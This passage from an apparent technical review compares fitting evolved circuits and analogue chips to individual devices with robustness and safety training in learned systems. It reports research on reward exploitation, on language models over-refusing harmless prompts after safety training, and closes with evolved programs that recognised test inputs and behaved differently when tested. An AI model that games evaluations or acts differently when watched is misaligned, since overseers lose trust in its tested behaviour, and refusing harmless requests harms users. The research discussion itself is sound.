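Giesen and colleagues proposed adding a small timing detector to every flip-flop, which would increase the chip's area by about 4%. The detectors check signals while the circuit is running and find the connection that has slowed down most. The system then switches to one of Rubin's stored alternatives. On the standard benchmarks, this took less than 190 milliseconds after a single part had aged. This repair would avoid days of remeasurement, but existing FPGAs don't contain the detectors.

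Verification is relatively easy with all these methods, because every chip still computes the same logic function. Only the timing has to be checked separately. That advantage disappears when the fitting process determines what the device computes.

### Evolution in liquid crystal

Julian Miller suggested that evolution might do better in a material richer in physical effects than silicon. Harding, Miller and Rietman tested this in *Evolution in Materio*, using the liquid crystal from an ordinary display. They removed the display's driver and connected the glass to a board of programmable switches. The genotype determined how 64 contacts were connected to outside lines, and set five voltages between −10 and +10 volts.

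The task was a version of Thompson's, with tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz. The output had to stay below 0.1 volts for the low tone and above it for the high one, and the score was the percentage of samples on the correct side. Each run had a population of 40 and lasted up to 100 generations, at about a minute per generation. Some runs failed. In the best-known result, the output was mostly low for one tone and mostly high for the other, but it wasn't steady.

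The evolved configuration stopped working even when it was reloaded into the same display, and the behaviour returned only after another two or three generations of evolution. Harding and colleagues could not tell whether the liquid crystal or some other component was unstable. They suspected that the liquid crystal's capacitance acted as a filter, but they had not proved that the liquid crystal did the computing.

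Copying such a configuration to a second display would not work without further evolution. But two or three minutes of evolution is a short time, and much less than the original run took. If each device needs only a little adjustment from a common starting point, fitting them separately may be practical.

### Neural networks trained on physical devices

Later researchers replaced evolution with gradient-based training, which adjusts many settings at once. Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2022) introduced a method for this in *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation*. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, works backwards from the error to find how each setting should change. That requires a mathematical model of every step, and a model of a physical device is never exact.

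Their method runs the real device forwards and uses the model only for the backward step. If *y* is the device's measured output, *L* the error, *θ* the settings, *m* the model and *η* the step size, each update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\left(\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!T}\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}$$

The error is therefore always the device's real error, and the model only has to give roughly the right direction for the correction. They used this method to train three physical systems to recognise handwritten digits: a vibrating metal plate (about 87% accuracy), an analogue electronic circuit (about 93%) and a laser pulse in a crystal (about 97%, with help from digital layers). An ordinary neural network does better than any of them, and the energy saving was a prospect, not a measured result.

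Analogue in-memory chips are closer to practical use. They store each weight of a neural network as the conductance of a memory cell. A voltage applied to a cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. The chip can therefore multiply and add without moving the weights between memory and processor, a transfer that uses much of the energy in a conventional computer.

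Yao, Wu and colleagues built such a system, described in *Fully hardware-implemented memristor convolutional neural network* (2020). They trained a network on an ordinary computer, copied the weights to the chips, and then retrained only the last layer on the hardware to compensate for its imperfections. The system recognised more than 96% of handwritten digits, and they reported over a hundred times the energy efficiency of a graphics processor.

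That saving comes from the way currents multiply and add, an effect all the chips share, so it doesn't measure the value of fitting each one. Retraining the last layer corrects for differences between chips that would otherwise reduce accuracy. If a common set of weights could work despite those differences, the manufacturer would keep nearly all the energy saving without training each chip.

### Training one network for many devices

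The usual way to obtain such weights is to add random errors to them during training. Suppose that each weight *w*<sub>i</sub> receives a small independent error with mean zero and variance *σ*². The expected error of the network is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(w+\delta)\big]\approx L(w)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i^2}$$

The second term is large when a slight change in a weight sharply increases the error. Training therefore moves towards settings where the exact weights matter less, even if those settings perform slightly worse on a perfect device. Evolution made the same trade in Thompson's five-bit example, where the population left the highest peak for a broader one.

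In *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020) measured the loss in accuracy. Their network sorted small photographs into ten classes and had 361,722 weights, each stored in a pair of memory cells. After training with noise, its accuracy on real cells was 93.7%, not appreciably lower than the digital version's.

Conductance in these cells falls over time, roughly as

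$$G(t)=G(t_0)\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu}$$

With a typical *ν* of 0.05, conductance falls by about 29% when the time since programming grows a thousandfold. Multiplying the output by one number would correct this if every cell drifted alike, but *ν* varies between cells, so some error remains. Joshi and colleagues kept accuracy above 93.5% for a day by recalibrating a small set of parameters. This takes much less work than retraining the network, but a day is short compared with the life of a product.

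Larger networks lose more accuracy. In *Analog Foundation Models* (2025), Büchel, Chalas and colleagues adapted language models with one to four billion parameters to analogue noise. The adapted models performed about as well as digital versions with weights rounded to four bits. Robustness therefore reduced accuracy about as much as that rounding does. The extra training also took computing power, but the manufacturer has to do it only once, however many chips it sells.

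### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the general case for fitting each design to its own device in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). Computer scientists separate software from hardware so that the same program runs identically on any suitable machine. The program is immortal in the sense that it outlives each machine. Hinton argued that the drawback is that manufacturers must fabricate hardware precisely and drive transistors hard enough to give clean zeros and ones.

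The separation was necessary when people had to write out every instruction, but a machine that learns from examples doesn't need it. Devices could differ in large and unknown ways in their connections and components, and each would learn settings that suit its own. Those settings would be useless on any other device, so what a device had learned would be lost when its hardware failed. Hinton called this mortal computation and expected it to save a great deal of energy and manufacturing cost. He thought it might be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts.

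Such a machine would need a way to learn that, unlike backpropagation, doesn't require a model of its hardware. Hinton proposed running the network forwards twice, once on real data and once on false data, and training each layer to respond strongly to the first and weakly to the second. This method had a 1.36% error rate on handwritten digits, about the same as backpropagation, but took around three times as many passes through the data. He tested it on conventional computers, so the result supports the learning method but not the predicted energy saving.

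The most obvious objection is that nobody could copy a trained device. A replacement would have to learn again, perhaps by imitating the outputs of the old one while it still works. Hinton suggested this method, called distillation, but it copies the behaviour only approximately. A company with a million devices would also need a million training runs, whereas digital machines can all load the same weights.

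Verification would be harder too. To be 95% confident that a device makes errors less than 0.1% of the time, a tester needs about 3,000 trials in a row without an error. One such test is enough for all identical digital copies, apart from manufacturing faults, but each individually trained device needs its own test, and another every time it has to be retrained because of drift.

The analogue chips suggest that two parts of Hinton's argument can be separated. Computing with currents saves energy, and giving up exact copies makes it easier to tolerate cheap, irregular hardware. Joshi and colleagues kept the analogue computation and still used one set of trained weights. The case for mortality is stronger when hardware is so irregular that no common settings would work, but then the saving in manufacturing has to cover the cost of all the training.

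### When separate fitting pays

Let *E*<sub>c</sub> be the energy per operation of the best common design and *E*<sub>f</sub> that of a fitted one. If a device performs *r* operations a year and each joule saved is worth *v*, fitting saves

$$s=v\,r\,(E_c-E_f)$$

per year. Suppose that the first fitting and test cost *C*<sub>1</sub>, that each later refitting and retest costs *C*<sub>2</sub>, and that the device needs refitting at intervals of *τ* years during a life of *L* years. It needs *L*/*τ* − 1 refits, so separate fitting pays if

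$$sL>C_1+\left(\frac{L}{\tau}-1\right)C_2$$

When every fitting costs the same amount *C*, this simplifies to *sτ* > *C*. The lifetime does not affect the result, because each fitting has to save more than it costs before the next one is due. A long life helps only if the device is stable or refitting is much cheaper than the first fitting. For the liquid crystal, *τ* was the time until someone next reloaded the configuration.

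Rubin's figures show that the answer depends strongly on the application. Separate routing saved an average of 0.76 picojoules per operation. Over ten years of continuous use at 100 million operations a second, that adds up to only 24 kilojoules, or less than a hundredth of a kilowatt-hour. A 100-watt computer that spent one day measuring the chip would use 360 times as much. For a small circuit on mains power, separate routing would never save as much energy as the measuring used.

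The same 24 kilojoules are worth far more in a battery-powered sensor, the kind of device Mehta had in mind. They equal the energy in about two AA batteries, and replacing the battery in a remote or implanted device can cost much more than a day of computing. A large chip could also justify the expense of fitting. If fitting halved the power of a 10-watt chip, it would save about 440 kilowatt-hours in ten years, worth $66 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. But the halving in Rubin's simulations applies at low voltages, and a chip that has to run fast would save much less.

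The calculation should also count the savings from easier kinds of fitting first. In Rubin's simulations, setting each chip's voltage and clock saved 1.45 picojoules, and choosing among stored routes saved another 0.39. Full measurement and rerouting would then have to be justified by the remaining 0.37. For an analogue network that loses no accuracy with common weights, *E*<sub>c</sub> and *E*<sub>f</sub> are practically equal, so separate training is never worthwhile.

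## How far the circuits are a model for learned systems

Joshi and colleagues trained a neural network to tolerate irregular memory cells. Ordinary digital hardware largely avoids this problem because every copy of a network has exactly the same weights, but the inputs still vary. A photograph may be blurred, a user may word a question unexpectedly, or an attacker may alter either input to cause an error.

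Training, like unconstrained evolution, uses anything that raises the score. Requiring reliability rules out some of what training would have used, so performance in the original conditions may fall.

Other papers make parts of this comparison. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which retells the story of Thompson's circuit, connects badly specified fitness functions to the concern in AI safety that systems will exploit flaws in their reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the loss of capability in language models during safety training back to the loss of accuracy in image classifiers when researchers made them robust. Neither paper compares what circuits and learned systems lose when they are made reliable, so that comparison is an inference.

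In another example from the collection, free search produced a more reliable design. Watson and Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. The textbook design steers smoothly, but many of the evolved robots spun their way to the light. Spinning looked inefficient, but it worked at high motor speeds where the textbook design failed, and it was less sensitive to differences between individual robots.

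### Fragile features in image classifiers

The nearest parallel to the circuits comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used a simple model to show why resisting adversarial examples can reduce accuracy. The classifier guesses a label *y*, either +1 or −1. One feature equals *y* 95% of the time. Each of *d* other features is almost pure noise, with mean *ηy* and variance 1, where *η* is tiny.

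Averaging the weak features makes them very informative. If *η* = 3/√*d*, the sign of their average is correct with probability

$$\Pr\left[\mathcal N\!\left(\eta,\tfrac1d\right)>0\right]=\Phi(\eta\sqrt d)=\Phi(3)\approx 99.9\%$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 2*η* can reverse the average. With 10,000 weak features, this takes a shift of only 0.06 in each, far less than their natural variation. The averaging classifier is then right about 0.1% of the time.

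Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this. If *p* is the reliability of the strong feature and a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − *δ*, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For *p* = 0.95, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can't exceed 19% under attack. One that uses only the strong feature gets 95% with or without an attack. Compared with a classifier whose ordinary accuracy is close to 100%, it loses nearly 5 points of ordinary accuracy and gains nearly 95 points in the worst case. More data would not reduce this loss, because the tradeoff is a property of the problem.

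They found the same pattern in real classifiers using adversarial training. At each step, this method looks for the small change to each image that harms the classifier most, then trains on the altered image. It resembles Thompson and Layzell's practice of scoring a circuit by its worst chip, and roboticists do something related when they vary the simulated conditions in training. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes:

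| Largest change to each colour value, out of 255 | Robust network, unaltered images | Robust network under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

The ordinary network classified 92.20% of unaltered images correctly, 12.6 points more than the network given the strongest version of adversarial training. Mixing unaltered images into that training recovered 5 of these points but reduced accuracy under attack by 4 points. When the training set was small, adversarial training sometimes improved accuracy on unaltered images, especially for handwritten digits, but the loss appeared as the amount of data grew.

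Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether the fragile features in real photographs are useful on their own. They picked a random class for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and gave it that label. Most of the labels now looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by chance. In a second version, they gave all images of one class the same new label, so that the visible features pointed to the wrong answer, and accuracy was still 43.7%.

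Ordinary training finds patterns that predict the label but that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to the training goal, which rewards accuracy without distinguishing robust features from fragile ones. The order of learning may also matter. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that standard training favours a misleading shortcut in one model problem.

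A learned system that relies on fragile features can sometimes be made robust without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a problem in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while training for robustness finds one that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

### Whether the accuracy gap has closed

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. The benchmarks include CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet, a much larger collection:

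| Benchmark and limit on the attacker | Points lost against the same architecture | Points lost against the best ordinary model | Mean accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, change to each colour value | 7.9 | 12.0 | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, total change to the image | 4.0 | 7.7 | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, change to each colour value | 14.0 | 29.5 | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, change to each colour value | 8.5 | 17.9 | 46.7% |

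The first column of losses is the better estimate of the accuracy lost by making a classifier robust, because the second also includes the effect of using a weaker architecture. The first column covers only the 90 classifiers for which Bunzel found the ordinary accuracy of the same architecture. Some of the robust classifiers had extra training data, which probably makes even this loss look smaller than it is.

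The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary classifiers has narrowed. On CIFAR-10, the average robust classifier published in 2020 was 15 points less accurate than the best ordinary model of the time. For those published in 2024, the gap was 8 points. On ImageNet, it fell from 30 points to 14. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in the comparison gets 93.6% of unaltered images right and 75.3% under attack. It is more accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary network that Tsipras and colleagues used in 2018, so most of the 12.6 points lost then can't have been inherent in the task. However, ordinary classifiers have improved too, and the newest robust classifier in the comparison dates from 2024.

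More recent methods still lose some ordinary accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes a technique that raised one network's accuracy against a group of attacks by 4.99%, with a modest drop in ordinary accuracy. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that standard adversarial training severely reduced the ordinary accuracy of models that connect images with text, but that a method that needs much less data largely avoided this loss.

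Larger datasets alone don't make vision models robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) tested 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against masks, noise, style changes and other alterations. On average, ten times as much data reduced the rate of successful attacks by 3.2%, and a model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%. At the rate for data, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would reduce successful attacks by only 13 or 14%.

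Developers can also make a model more robust by using more computation when it runs. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports large gains from modest extra computation per answer, provided that training has prepared the model to apply security rules. The model then gives up less accuracy but uses more computation, much as a chip designer can keep a circuit's speed by raising the voltage.

### What safety training does to language models

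Researchers use the terms "alignment tax" and "safety tax" for the capability a language model loses when it is trained to refuse harmful requests. This resembles the circuits less closely than adversarial training does, because a robust classifier has to do the same task in more conditions, whereas safety training changes the task by requiring the model to decline some requests it used to fulfil.

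Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the loss in three models that reason step by step before answering. They trained each one on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. One dataset contained short, direct refusals, and the other, called SafeChain, contained long reasoning. They then tested the models on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions:

| Model | Safety data | GPQA accuracy, before and after | Harmful answers, before and after |
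|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | Direct refusals | 58.6% → 35.4% | 60.4% → 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 58.6% → 51.5% | 60.4% → 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | Direct refusals | 55.6% → 40.4% | 50.7% → 6.3% |
| DeepSeek32B | SafeChain | 55.6% → 54.6% | 50.7% → 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | Direct refusals | 49.5% → 34.9% | 29.5% → 1.2% |
| LIMO32B | SafeChain | 49.5% → 41.4% | 29.5% → 30.5% |

Huang and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their figures support a weaker claim. LIMO32B lost 8 points with SafeChain without becoming safer, so it didn't trade those points for safety. The direct refusals, which came with a short, fixed line of reasoning, may have trained the models to answer without reasoning first. These losses resemble the result of a poor search, so they are weak evidence about how good the best safe model could be.

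Later work found much smaller losses. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) used low-rank adaptation, which restricts training to a small, simple adjustment of the weights, and made reasoning models safer without weakening their reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic texts to a model's original training data, which had only a marginal effect on general capability.

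Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained models on safety and reasoning together. At each step, they calculated one update that would improve safety, *g*<sub>s</sub>, and one that would improve reasoning, *g*<sub>r</sub>. When the two conflicted, meaning that their inner product was negative, they removed the conflicting part of the safety update:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\langle g_s,g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

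For small steps, the corrected update doesn't worsen performance on the reasoning data. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. In versions with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, the average on those five tests rose slightly.

These averages probably understate the loss. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8 to 33.7 on one of the coding tests, even though it had received extra training in mathematics and coding that the original model had not. When Sun and colleagues left out that extra training, the score was 30.1. A better reference would be a model with the extra training but no safety training, just as a fair test of evolved circuits gives the nominal search as many trials as the robust one.

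Safety training caused a larger loss on another measure, raising the model's refusal rate from 4.7% to 47.7% on harmless prompts chosen because they resemble harmful ones. Judging by the matching safety scores, this is the version whose capability had barely changed. Sun and colleagues then added harmless prompts to the training, which reduced refusals to 22.3% but lowered the average on two safety tests from 99.0 to 96.1. The refusal rate should be lower for everyday questions, but a mathematics test would not detect the problem.

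Kim and colleagues' evolved filters had the same kind of hidden loss, since they needed no more components but were less accurate. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) proposes a broader measure for language models, which is how much less useful a model is on harmless questions than one without safety training. It applies this measure to each language separately, because an average could hide a large loss for speakers of one language.

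### Patterns that new data doesn't remove

The distinction between shared and device-specific effects carries over to learned systems, but there the fragile features are shared. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on their relabelled images and found that the types that learned most from them were also the most vulnerable to attacks designed for the original network. The networks had evidently picked up similar patterns, which exist in the photographs rather than in any one network's weights.

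*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates these cases from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of weights. An evolved circuit gains performance from its chip's quirks, but bugs may not help a network in the same way. Ilyas and colleagues cite an experiment by Nakkiran in which attacks designed not to work on other networks contained nothing that a new network could use to learn to classify images. If bugs contribute nothing to accuracy, removing them need not reduce it.

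A chance pattern in the training data is a closer counterpart to a device-specific gain. Tsipras and colleagues note that even fair coin tosses rarely split evenly, and that ordinary training will use these imbalances. One of their simple digit classifiers scored 98.4% on its training images and 92.1% on new ones. Those 6 points existed only on the training images, as an evolved circuit's advantage may exist only on its own chip.

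Machine-learning researchers routinely expose such false gains by testing on new data, which is like trying a circuit on new chips. Fragile features pass this test because new photographs from the same source contain them too. They resemble the slow timing effect in the tone discriminator, which may exist on every chip of that type but shifts with temperature. Testing more chips at the same temperature would not reveal that shift, just as testing more unaltered photographs would not reveal that the features are fragile. The extra accuracy is still real for anyone whose photographs won't be tampered with.

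### Conditions that nobody can list

The comparison is weakest in testing. A chip manufacturer can specify a range of temperatures and voltages, and test a random sample of chips to estimate how often others will fail. That estimate does not predict the failure rate when an attacker chooses the cases, because the attacker will look for the worst ones.

Even a narrow operating envelope can be impossible to test completely. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each can change by up to 8 steps in either direction, one image has up to 17<sup>3072</sup> versions, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Researchers therefore search for versions that cause errors, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. Tsipras and colleagues note that later attacks defeated many early defences. Researchers can formally verify some networks, but the proof covers only the changes it specifies.

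Someone also has to decide which changes to include, and the right set depends on the application, according to Tsipras and colleagues. In Zimmerli's tests, adversarial training helped one type of network cope with changes in structure but not in colour. A language model accepts any text, so even a small change is hard to define. The evolved radio circuits also depended on something nobody had listed, the presence of nearby computers, but an engineer could add those to the test conditions, and nobody was using them to make the circuits fail.

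A learned system may also behave differently during a test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an experiment by Charles Ofria with self-copying computer programs. Ofria wanted to stop mutations from making the programs copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that was faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. When he made the test inputs match those of the normal environment, the programs evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance. He solved the problem by tracking how fast the programs copied themselves in the normal environment.
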